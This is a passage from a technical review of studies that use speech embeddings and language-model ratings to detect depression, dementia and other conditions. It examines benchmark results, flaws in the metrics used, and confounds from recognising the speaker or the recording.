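There are several reasons to doubt this. Probes trained on one respiratory or voice dataset reached only 0.57 to 0.69 on another, so it would be surprising if they worked better on less similar conditions. Transfer in the opposite direction never exceeded 0.60. The figure is also very weak evidence about depression, because the researchers pooled the datasets within each group, and the emotion datasets contain about 8,800 clips while the depression dataset has 275 recordings. If they pooled the recordings directly,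 about 97% of the test recordings were of actors expressing emotions.

The choice of model may explain much of the AUC of 0.83. The embeddings of a model trained on emotion probably differ from clip to clip mainly because of emotion, so a probe trained on almost any label would tend to sort the actors' clips by emotion, in one direction or the other. Perhaps people with a cough do sound unhappier, which would make the direction meaningful. The researchers could check by shuffling the respiratory labels and retraining the probes many times. If shuffled labels often gave AUCs near 0.83 or 0.17, the original result would not be evidence of a link between the conditions.

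### Speech and text in thirteen datasets

SpeechDx tested only sound. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 frozen speech models with 13 frozen text models, using recordings and their transcripts. Its 13 datasets cover Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism in English, Chinese, Greek, French and Dutch. The researchers trained the same small network with the same settings on each model's embeddings, so that differences in tuning would not affect the comparison.

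The table gives balanced accuracy for the Alzheimer's datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients and the share of controls that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. E5 is a text model trained to produce embeddings. Llama-3.1-8B is newer and smaller than the LLaMA model in the Emory studies.

| Dataset | Language of the test | WavLM large (speech) | Llama-3.1-8B (text) | E5 large (text) |
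|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITT | English | 80.5% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| ADReSS | English | 81.2% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| ADReSSo | English | 84.4% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| ADReSS-M | Greek | 71.2% | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| TAUKADIAL | English and Chinese | 60.4% | 56.6% | 59.8% |

On English recordings, the text models did about as well as WavLM or slightly better. After training almost entirely on English speakers, WavLM did clearly better than the text models on Greek ones. A text model that knows little Greek can't produce a useful embedding of a Greek transcript, whereas slow speech and long pauses sound similar in both languages. The multilingual version of E5 reached 72.9%, which suggests that the text models' main problem was the language.

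On Dutch recordings, WavLM detected autism much better from speech (81.9%) than Llama did from text (70.8%). On a French dataset WavLM reached 94.2%, and the researchers did not test text models because many children, with and without autism, had said exactly the same words. WavLM was trained only on English, so it probably relied on how the children spoke rather than what they said.

Combining speech and text added little. Dong and colleagues joined WavLM and E5 in eight ways. Averaged over the datasets for each condition, the best combination was slightly worse than WavLM alone for Alzheimer's disease and autism, and less than 2 points better for depression.

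### Good scores from finding almost nobody

WavLM's weighted F1 for depression was 81.2% over six datasets, but a high weighted F1 can be misleading. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for healthy people and the F1 for depressed people in proportion to group size, so when most people in a test are healthy, a model that labels everyone as healthy scores well. On EATD, a Chinese dataset, such a model would score 79.6%, and ten of the 15 speech models scored exactly that.

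Each model's accuracy and balanced accuracy together determine how many depressed people it found. The EATD test set had 79 people, 11 of them depressed. WavLM classified 69 people correctly, an accuracy of 87.3%, and its balanced accuracy was 54.5%. Both figures are possible only if it classified all 68 healthy people correctly and found one of the 11 depressed people. The same calculation works for two English datasets, DAIC-WOZ and its extended version.

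| Dataset | People tested | Depressed | Found by WavLM | Found by Llama | WavLM's weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 35 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 63.8% |
| Extended DAIC | 56 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 74.1% |
| EATD | 79 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 82.5% |

WavLM therefore detected six of the 35 depressed people in these three tests, and Llama detected four. The model's weighted F1 was highest on the dataset where it detected the fewest depressed people.

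The embeddings may still contain information about depression. Dong and colleagues describe no correction for the unequal group sizes, and a network trained on mostly healthy people will rarely give anyone a probability of depression above one half. A lower threshold might have identified many more of the people with depression. The study doesn't report an AUC, which would have helped to settle this because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

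The study lists 47 test interviews for DAIC-WOZ, but all its accuracies there are multiples of 1/35, so they probably come from the 35 validation interviews. The 2023 depression study compared WavLM's layers on the same validation interviews.

WavLM did much better on the other depression datasets. It reached 87.8% on D-VLOG, a collection of English video blogs, and 100% on CMDC, which has a test set of 18 people. Text models did even better on the video blogs, with 92.7% for E5 and 90.8% for Llama. Video bloggers choose their own topics, and some may talk openly about being depressed, so a text model might succeed by recognising the topic.

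Dong and colleagues also trained combined models on one dataset and tested them on another. Models trained on English data mostly kept a weighted F1 above 70% on other English datasets. The evidence is weaker for Alzheimer's disease, because at least some of the ADReSS data come from the same Pittsburgh study as PITT, so the training and test sets may share speakers.

### Handcrafted features against embeddings

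Neither benchmark included handcrafted features, so a clinical team can't use them to judge whether an embedding is worth using instead of simpler measurements. Three other studies compare embeddings with handcrafted features directly, and their results conflict.

The oldest study, *Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings Are No Swiss Army Knife* (Gosztolya, Vetráb and colleagues, 2024), is about multiple sclerosis. The researchers recorded 23 Hungarian patients and 22 healthy people of similar age, sex and education as they gave an opinion on vegetarianism, retold an anecdote and read out nonsense syllables. The features included embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, fine-tuned to transcribe Hungarian, and two handcrafted sets. ComParE has 6,373 statistics about the energy, spectrum and voicing of the sound, while eGeMAPS has 88, covering properties such as pitch, irregularities in the vibration of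 the vocal folds, and the resonances of the vocal tract.

ComParE had the highest AUC, averaging 0.865 over the three tasks. The two best versions of wav2vec 2.0 averaged 0.792 and 0.796, about the same as the 88 eGeMAPS features at 0.797. On the nonsense syllables, ComParE and wav2vec 2.0 were almost equal, at 0.879 and 0.874. ComParE's lead came from the opinion and anecdote tasks, where people spoke freely.

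With 45 speakers, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.865 is roughly ±0.11, so the lead over wav2vec 2.0 could be due to chance. Gosztolya and colleagues did not test the difference because, they said, their methods give the same result on every run. Resampling the speakers would have shown how much the gap depends on who took part.

*HPP-Voice* (Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests the opposite. The researchers recorded 6,760 Israeli adults counting aloud in Hebrew for 30 seconds and compared how well 14 embeddings predicted 15 health conditions. The handcrafted baseline was mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), usually 13 numbers that describe the overall shape of the sound spectrum. Every embedding predicted the speaker's sex almost perfectly, so the researchers analysed men and women separately. They also gave every model the person's age, so that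 any gain over age alone would come from the voice.

They focused on sleep apnoea in men because they had measured it over three nights with a monitoring device, while most other labels came from questionnaires. Age alone had an AUC of 0.57, and age with MFCCs had 0.56. The best embedding reached 0.64 and came from the x-vector, a network with 4.2 million weights trained to recognise speakers. WavLM, which has about 75 times as many weights, also beat age alone but did less well than the x-vector.

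About 15% of the 1,993 men had sleep apnoea, so the sampling error is roughly ±0.04, much smaller than in the Hungarian study. The improvement over age is probably real, though 0.64 is the best of 14 results and still indicates weak prediction. It is less clear what the x-vector picked up. Sleep apnoea is more common in heavier men, and a network that recognises speakers may represent the size of the throat and body. Krongauz and colleagues compared the x-vector with age but not with weight, which might predict sleep apnoea just as well.

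For the other conditions the embeddings did little better. The best AUC was 0.61 for asthma in men, 0.61 for smoking in women and 0.59 for anxiety in women. The best AUC for insomnia in men was 0.65, but only about 1.2% of the men (about 24 people) reported it, too few to rank the embeddings.

### Why the advantage reverses

In the third study, embeddings worked better for some targets and handcrafted features for another, using the same recordings. Kopar, Rane and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Binary*) analysed 5,754 recordings of 593 older Germans taking six standard cognitive tests, such as naming as many words beginning with S as they could. They predicted three levels of outcome: the score on a single test, a combined score for an ability such as language or memory, and overall cognitive status. They compared eGeMAPS with frozen embeddings from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and tested the best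 models on 119 people whose recordings had not been used to build them.

| Target | Recording used | Best features | Result in development | Result on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words beginning with S | same test | HuBERT | r = 0.85 | r = 0.80 |
| Language score | words beginning with S | HuBERT | r = 0.70 | r = 0.68 |
| Total score | word-list recall | HuBERT | r = 0.58 | r = 0.49 |
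| Total score, split at 85 | word-list recall | HuBERT | 70% | 65% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | short screening test | eGeMAPS | 62% | 63% |

The first three rows give the correlation between predicted and actual scores, and the last two give balanced accuracy. The closer the target is to what the person did in the recording, the better the prediction. Kopar and colleagues explain this by dilution. Naming words that begin with S tests a narrow ability very well, but a total score also covers memory and drawing, which the recording reflects only indirectly. The short screening test showed the opposite pattern. Nearly everyone gets its easy questions right, so its own score varies little, but the way people speak during it gives some information about their general condition.

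HuBERT's best result may largely reflect how many words people said. The version that Kopar and colleagues used had been further trained to transcribe English, so its output should distinguish speech from silence very well. The researchers kept the pauses in the recordings and averaged HuBERT's output over time. Somebody who names 20 words leaves less silence than somebody who names eight, and the average probably reflects that. Predicting this score is useful for automatic scoring, but it is very different from detecting a disease.

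The handcrafted features that mattered most for mild cognitive impairment measured variation. People with the impairment had less stable pitch, and the balance between low and high frequencies in their voices varied more. The researchers averaged HuBERT's features over time, which removes much of this variation. eGeMAPS keeps it by including measures of how much pitch and loudness vary. In the Hungarian study, however, adding the standard deviation to the average raised wav2vec 2.0's AUC by only 0.03 for one layer and 0.004 for another, so pooling is probably only part of the explanation.

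The definition of the label may matter more. HuBERT did best at predicting whether the total score was above or below 85, but not at predicting mild cognitive impairment, although both are yes-or-no outcomes based on the same kind of testing. The diagnosis requires a score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average for healthy people of similar age and background. Older people tend to get lower raw scores, and embeddings contain a lot of information about a speaker's age and sex, so a model can predict a raw score partly from the speaker's age. Once the label is adjusted for age, this no longer helps, and the embedding may lose its advantage.

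The split at 85 also divides the participants roughly in half, whereas only 27% of the recording sessions came from people with the impairment. The 88 eGeMAPS features have an advantage over an embedding of 1,024 numbers when there are fewer cases to learn from. The number of features can't determine the result by itself, since the longest feature list performed best in the Hungarian study, but that study used a linear classifier carefully tuned against overfitting.

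The size of the reversal is unknown because Kopar and colleagues report only the best result for mild cognitive impairment, not HuBERT's. The 63% on new people comes from 31 people with the impairment and 88 without, so its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 73%, and HuBERT's score could easily fall within it. The researchers did not include age, sex or education as predictors, which they list as a limitation. Adding these to both sets of features would show how much of HuBERT's advantage on the raw scores comes from recognising older speakers.

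## Transfer from language: embeddings and direct ratings by a language model

Researchers use language models in two ways to measure health from what a patient says. One is to compute a text embedding with a frozen model and train a small model to predict a score from it. The Emory teams did this with LLaMA, and the embeddings mostly did worse than sentiment scores on clinical diagnoses. The other is to prompt a chat model to fill in the clinical scale itself, which in principle needs no labelled patients and is the purest case of transfer.

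### One answer, two uses

Suppose an interviewer asks a patient about her week. After four seconds of silence, she says slowly, "I get maybe four hours of sleep. My sister comes on Sundays and I used to look forward to it, but now I cancel."

An embedding model turns the patient's answer into perhaps 4,096 numbers. A regressor, a small model trained on patients with known scores, then uses those numbers to compute a total score, say 19 points. A clinician can't see which part of the answer produced the 19.

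A direct rating gives one number per symptom. On the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), clinicians score ten items from 0 to 6. A chat model might return 4 for reduced sleep and 3 for inability to feel, and quote the patient's words that support each score so that a clinician can check them. If the patient says nothing about appetite, the model has to guess that score or assume that the symptom is absent.

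Usually neither method receives the silence or the slow speech.

### Weekly voice diaries

*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested text embeddings on 3,151 voice diaries from 284 German-speaking adults, 128 with current or past major depression and 156 healthy. Each week a phone app asked how they had felt over the past week, and they talked for one to three minutes. The researchers paired each diary with the person's score on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 63.

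They trained the same type of regressor on each kind of feature and split the data by participant. The table shows the average error in BDI points and R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average score.

| Features | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None (average score for everyone) | 6.24 | −0.01 |
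| Timing and word counts | 5.83 | −0.09 |
| WavLM, base version | 5.72 | 0.00 |
| Best speech model (wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on emotion) | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| Word frequencies | 5.23 | 0.19 |
| Best text embedding (Qwen3-8B) | 4.65 | 0.34 |
| Two text embeddings combined | 4.37 | 0.41 |

An R² of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between predicted and actual scores, and an R² of 0.41 corresponds to about 0.64. Adding sound to the text helped less than adding another text embedding.

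The design put the speech models at a disadvantage. They received at most 60 seconds of each diary, while the text models received the whole transcript. The researchers also used small versions of the speech models and averaged only the last layer, which did poorly in some of the earlier layer comparisons.

Much of the text models' success may come from telling patients and healthy people apart. The average BDI was 12.1 for the patients' diaries and 3.5 for the healthy people's. Based on these averages and the spread of the scores, a model given only each person's group would reach an R² of about 0.28. When the researchers used only the patients, the best text embedding had an R² of 0.20 and an average error of 6.74.

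Individual predictions were imprecise. About 95% of the errors fell between −12 and +13 points, while the band for mild depression (14 to 19) is only six points wide. For people with at least ten diaries, the researchers trained personal models to predict the change from week to week. These models performed near chance at detecting a worsening of three or five points and only slightly better at seven. Emden and colleagues call this a negative result, yet they suggest using the method to flag a worsening of seven to ten points, which their data hardly support.

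To learn what the embeddings relied on, the researchers altered the transcripts before embedding them. Removing the topic words, which left only function words such as "I", "not" and "but", worsened the predictions most. Shuffling the words within each sentence and removing the function words had the next largest effects, and replacing every word with its dictionary form had the smallest. The predictions therefore depend mainly on topic but also on grammar, which can change the meaning of the same words, as in "I was tired, not sad" and "I was sad, not tired". Some of the loss from shuffling may occur only because the model learned from normal sentences and shuffled text is unfamiliar to it.

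Relying on topic can produce wrong scores. Diaries about distress and treatment had an average BDI of 12.9, and diaries about working in a school had an average of 2.0, but only 45 people recorded the school diaries. A regressor could learn that talk of lessons and pupils means a low score, and would then underestimate a depressed teacher's score.

Emden and colleagues did not check their transcripts by hand, so their study can't show how much transcription quality matters. Other studies suggest a modest effect in most cases. Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, compared automatic and manual transcripts of eight English interviews and found that matched utterances shared about 75% of their words. When Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones, a median of 5% of screening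 decisions changed, though 37% changed with one set-up.

Automatic transcripts can even be better than human ones if they keep something that a typist leaves out. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) marked the pauses in automatic transcripts of clinical interviews. The language model Mistral then rated dementia with an average error of 1.17, compared with 1.29 from human transcripts.

### Rating the scale item by item

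*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) tested direct rating on 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each half-hour interview, a trained research assistant administered and scored the MADRS. The researchers gave 25 open models the part of the transcript about one symptom, a definition of that symptom, a description of what the scores mean, and some rated excerpts as few-shot examples.

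The table shows the average distance from the research assistant's score on each item, for three of the best models.

| Symptom | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | Llama 4 Scout | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced appetite | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Pessimistic thoughts | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Inner tension | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Lassitude (difficulty getting started) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
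| Inability to feel | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Concentration difficulties | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Reported sadness | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reduced sleep | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Apparent sadness | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.98 |

An average error below one point on a seven-point scale is fairly good, but the error also depends on how common each symptom is. If most patients ate normally, a model that always answered 0 for appetite would also have a low error. Kebe and colleagues partly accounted for this with a statistical model that adjusted for severity. Appetite, suicidal thoughts and inner tension were still among the easiest items to rate, and inability to feel and apparent sadness were the hardest.

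Scoring the items separately and adding the scores gave more accurate totals than asking for the total directly. For Qwen 2.5, the average error on the 60-point total was 3.80 with the sum and 5.53 with the direct question. Qwen's average error per item was 0.74. If the errors on the ten items were independent, they would partly cancel and leave an error of about 0.74 × √10 = 2.3 in the total. If they all went in the same direction, the error would be 7.4. The actual error of 3.80 lies between the two, so a model that rates one of a patient's symptoms too high tends to rate the others too high as well.

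Removing the written definitions and examples from the prompts of one 80-billion-weight model raised its average error per item from 0.88 to 1.15. In a version of the same model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the error rose only from 0.89 to 0.97.

Commercial models have not clearly done better. Fodor and colleagues used the same style of prompt on 251 interviews from drug trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open Llama 3.3 all had average errors of 4.0 to 4.1 points on the total score and correlations of about 0.85 with expert reviewers. GPT-4.1 was weak at rating suicidal thoughts, perhaps because its safety training makes it cautious on that subject.

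Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTS*, used a separate model agent for each symptom on the Hamilton depression scale, which is also clinician-rated. The agents reached an ICC of 0.877 with human raters after the team added experts' written conventions to the prompts, such as not counting insomnia that has an obvious outside cause.

### Prompting and trained heads on the same interviews

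In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, Merzougui, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings with direct ratings by a language model on DAIC-WOZ, where the animated interviewer does not go through a depression scale. They had each model score the eight PHQ-8 items and added up the scores.

They either prompted the model without examples, trained a small head on the frozen model, or lightly fine-tuned it. Each cell shows F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, followed by the average error on the 24-point total.

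| Model | Prompt only | Head on frozen model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 / 3.45 | 0.74 / 3.86 | 0.70 / 3.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 / 4.02 | 0.61 / 4.23 | 0.67 / 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.62 / 3.17 | 0.73 / 3.87 | 0.73 / 3.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 / 3.47 | not tested | not tested |

For all three open models, prompting gave a lower error than training a head, and for two of them a better F1. This is probably because a head has to be trained on about a hundred interviews to find which numbers in the embedding relate to sleep or guilt, while a prompt names the symptom. The speech probes in SpeechDx had errors above 5 points on interviews from the extended version of this collection, which suggests that the words contain more information about the PHQ-8 than the sound does.

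The ranking is uncertain because the test set has only 47 people. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered Gemini's F1 from 0.84 to 0.75, and adding two lowered Mistral's from 0.78 to 0.60. Merzougui and colleagues also chose their prompts using labelled validation interviews, so even the zero-shot results relied on some patient data. They warn that the models' pretraining data may have included the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. All the models were least accurate for people with no symptoms or mild ones, who would make up most of the people in a screening programme.

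### How much the score depends on the set-up

Lin varied the model, the wording, the answer format and the scoring rule to make 880 raters, and applied all of them to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Some raters used the most likely answer, while others used the expected value, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability. If a model gives the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the most likely answer is 2 and the expected value is 1.9.

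The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, and stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. This concerns disagreement between different raters. The section on reliability covers whether the same rater gives consistent scores.

Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B both had good AUCs (0.81 and 0.80) but flagged very different numbers of people. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. The two models rank people about equally well, but Mistral's scores are much higher overall, which does not affect the AUC. Even swapping the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

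Labelled patients from the clinic reduce the problem. When Lin used 40 of them to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. So a clinic needs some labelled patients before it can act on a direct rating, even though the model can produce one without them. Lin tested only open models of up to 21 billion weights and did not let them reason before answering. The larger ones ranked people better, and stronger models may vary less.

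### Signs that a transcript leaves out

The MADRS has two items for sadness. Reported sadness depends on what patients say about their mood, and apparent sadness depends on what the rater sees in their face and posture. Comparing the two is a convenient way to test what words can convey. All three models in the table did worse on apparent sadness than on reported sadness, though by only 0.04 to 0.17 of a point. Sleep was almost as difficult to rate as apparent sadness, although patients report it in words, so the lack of visual information doesn't explain all the errors.

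The models probably did as well as they did on apparent sadness because people who look sad usually also say they feel sad. The interviewers also asked what other people had said about the patient's appearance. A model can therefore infer from the conversation how sad a patient looks, but it will be wrong about a patient who denies feeling low while close to tears, which is when the clinician's observation matters most.

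Slowing is even harder to detect from a transcript, because a transcript doesn't record timing. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment*, recorded 86 Chinese patients with major depression and 83 healthy people doing short speaking tasks. The patients said an average of 392 words in 172 seconds, or about 137 words a minute, and the healthy people said 519 words in 125 seconds, or about 249 a minute. The word counts differ by a quarter, but the speeds, which a transcript leaves out, differ by almost half. Vail and colleagues filtered out long silences before transcription because the software tends to invent words there, although they note that long delays in speech can be a symptom.

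Newer models still have this limit, but they recognise it more often. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on transcripts of three acted interviews. The models marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, and an expert panel set the correct answers. For comparison, 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, watched the videos. The two best models were right on 72% of items and the average clinician on 68%.

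Nine of the 100 items, such as restlessness or a reduced display of emotion, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" for 63% of these, while the clinicians almost never did. Excluding the nine items raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 81% to 85% for the depressed patient and from 60% to 66% for the patient with schizophrenia. Three acted scenarios are too few to rank models against clinicians. But the option to decline is useful, and the PHQ-8 and MADRS prompts in the other studies required a score for every item.

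### When patients have already stated their symptoms

One objection to all these results is that the model may be summarising what patients report instead of measuring their behaviour. If an interviewer asks about sleep and the patient says that she sleeps four hours, the model can score her sleep as disturbed from that answer alone.

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 110 people at a university. Each person had two interviews, one about their life in general, including work, relationships, sleep and health, and one with ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression. The score to predict was the number of symptoms. Everyone also filled in the PHQ-9. The table shows how well the models' estimates correlated with each measure.

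| Model | Symptom interview → symptom count | Life interview → symptom count | Symptom interview → PHQ-9 | Life interview → PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The 0.90 mostly shows that a model can count the "yes" answers in a spoken interview. When Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the separate questionnaire, the advantage of the symptom interview disappeared. They conclude that comparing a model with another scorer of the same interview measures how well the two agree and does not show that the model can detect depression.

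The same caution applies to the drug-trial and MADRS results above, where the interviewer asked about every symptom on the scale. The ratings can still be useful, since clinicians also base most of their scores on what patients tell them, and trials need consistent scorers. But Fodor and colleagues found that agreement on this scale was not enough to catch bad human ratings. They tried to identify the interviews that reviewers had judged to be wrongly scored by comparing the original ratings with a second set of scores. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method achieved about 0.70 with the reviewers' own scores and 0.05 to 0.11 with GPT-4.1's.

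The life interviews are better evidence for the models. Estimates from them correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.49 to 0.55, almost as well as the symptom interview's own score (0.58). The objection still partly applies, because the questions covered sleep and mental health, and people also mention symptoms unprompted. One participant described chronic fatigue when asked about the challenges in her life. Removing the sleep or the appetite item from the score made almost no difference, so those two items alone do not explain the result. The models also mistook past distress for present distress, which suggests they relied more on statements about depression than on signs of it.

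Lin's results show that models infer symptoms people do not state, though this does not always help. Telling the models to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported, and to treat the rest as absent, lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. Many of the positive results therefore came from inference, and most of Lin's raters flagged too many people.

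A model can also gain accuracy from the interviewer's words. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that many models trained on DAIC-WOZ get their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts. Lin's raters had a median AUC of only 0.59 when given only the interviewer's words, so this is a smaller problem for models not trained on those interviews.

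The Chinese recordings show most clearly what words contribute when nobody asks about symptoms. Participants described pictures of a cat or a car accident, listed fruits or cities, and talked briefly about things like their favourite food. Psychiatrists supplied the diagnoses. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over the two groups and the six kinds of classifier the researchers trained. Chance is about 50.

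| Task | Handcrafted voice features | Video embedding | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short personal questions | 84 | 83 | 61 |
| Describing pictures | 84 | 84 | 64 |
| Listing words | 80 | 79 | 62 |

In the Chinese study, text did far worse than voice and video. The reverse was true of the German diaries, where text embeddings did best and the speech models were close to useless. The two studies differ in language, labels and speech features, and the Chinese test set had only about 34 people, so each figure is uncertain. The sound and video of patients may also have differed from those of healthy people for reasons other than illness. Still, the simplest explanation is that people were asked different questions. The German app asked them how they had felt, so their words answered something very close to the questionnaire. A description of a cat contains much less about a person's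 mood, and what remains is mostly in how the person speaks and looks.

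## Confounds: when the model recognises the speaker or the dataset

In the Chinese study where people described cats and favourite foods, voice and video separated patients from healthy people well. Depression may explain that, but so might any other difference between the two groups of recordings. Such a difference is a confound if it correlates with the label in one dataset but isn't part of the illness. The microphone, the room, the interviewer's questions and the speakers' ages can all be confounds.

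Two other problems look similar. For example, a team might record patients in a hospital room with a humming fan and healthy volunteers in a quiet office.

- If several patients in the training data happen to have husky voices, the classifier may learn that husky voices mean illness. This is overfitting, and it shows up as soon as the team tests new people from the same study.
- The hum is a confound, like the separate recording rooms in the first section, and testing new people from the same study doesn't expose it.
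- Slow speech is a real sign of depression but not a specific one, because Parkinson's disease or a sleepless night can slow people down too. The classifier may keep working in other hospitals, but it will also flag people who aren't depressed.

Some cases are hard to classify. In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined nearly ten thousand utterances from the DAIC-WOZ interviews and found negative sentiment much more often in the speech of depressed people. They call this a confounder, because a model that relies on gloomy words will miss patients who keep up a cheerful front. But depression makes people talk gloomily, whereas it doesn't cause background noise such as a fan's hum, so gloomy talk is better described as a real sign of depression that some patients hide.

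### Why embeddings contain the speaker and the room

A network that fills in hidden stretches of speech can use anything that stays the same throughout a recording, including the voice and the background. WavLM is also trained on overlapping voices, which further encourages the use of such cues.

In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) used probes on pretrained models' embeddings of short commands to smart speakers. The probes identified 1,038 speakers almost perfectly. They also detected gender, age group, dialect and whether English was the speaker's first language better than chance, though only gender detection was close to perfect. Of the pretrained models, the large WavLM contained the most information of this kind.

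Pooling probably makes the problem worse, because averaging over time cancels out individual speech sounds and keeps whatever is constant, such as the speaker's voice, the echo of the room and the microphone.

The first probes that Herron and colleagues trained did far better on the training speakers than on new ones, because the probes had learned which group each individual belonged to. The team had to add a step that penalised the probes for recognising individuals. A clinical probe trained on a hundred patients can also learn which group each patient belongs to, and it has far fewer people to learn from.

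Embeddings also contain information about the recording conditions. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used ADReSSo, a dementia dataset in which people describe the Cookie Theft picture. A linear probe on HuBERT's embeddings of the full recordings explained about 80% of the variation in background noise and, in the early layers, about 60% of the variation in echo.

### Recognising the speaker

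Yeh and colleagues isolated the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test sets. They set aside 38 of the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants and used half of each one's speech segments as the test set. They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One contained only other participants' speech, while the other included 714 segments (14%) from the unused half of the test speakers' interviews.

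The table shows accuracy at labelling segments as depressed or not. The last column shows how often the model could also identify the speaker after training on the same people, where chance is 2.6%.

| Model | New speakers | Shared speakers | Names the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen, linear probe | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned, linear probe | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
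| wav2vec 2.0, frozen, mix of all layers | 64.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned, mix of all layers | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| XLS-R, frozen, plus eGeMAPS | 57.3% | 62.3% | 8.3% |

The near-perfect scores come from fine-tuned models, which have enough free weights to memorise each voice. The frozen probe gained less from shared speakers, but it also scored near a coin toss without them. Even 70.3% is unimpressive, because labelling everyone as not depressed would be right about 70% of the time if the test speakers were like the whole dataset, in which 133 of 189 people were not depressed. In the same row, Yeh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.738, averaged over the two groups, which can't exceed the accuracy if both describe the same predictions.

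The model using XLS-R and eGeMAPS was the only one that could barely identify the speakers, and it also gained least from having the same speakers in the training and test data. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the other models depend on speaker identity. However, each participant gave only one interview, so segments from the same speaker also shared a room, microphone and day. The experiment therefore can't distinguish recognising a voice from recognising a recording session.

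The team also tried to remove speaker identity through adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to identify the speaker and the main network is trained to make it fail. With the fine-tuned linear probe, speaker identification fell only to 67%, and accuracy on new speakers rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. With the fine-tuned mix of layers, accuracy on new speakers fell from 70.3% to 66.6%. Adversarial training is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the speakers in the training and test sets separate.

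It is unclear how often studies still put the same people in training and test data. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of 66 studies, at least six of which did so. Another 16 described their methods too vaguely for the reviewers to tell.

A reader with access to the data can measure how much of a leaky score comes from recognising people. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffle the diagnoses between people but give all of one person's recordings the same new label. The new labels are unrelated to disease but still consistent for each person, so a classifier that beats chance must be recognising people.

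They tried this on phone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, each of whom had contributed at least 100 voice samples. With shuffled labels, the AUC centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true labels was no higher, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. On finger tapping, the AUC was higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones, which suggests the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

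The problem also arises with movement data. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers could tell the children apart without error.

### Recognising the dataset

Clinical speech datasets are small, so researchers are tempted to pool several. *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) shows how pooling can reward a model for recognising which dataset a recording came from, even when no speaker appears in both training and test data.

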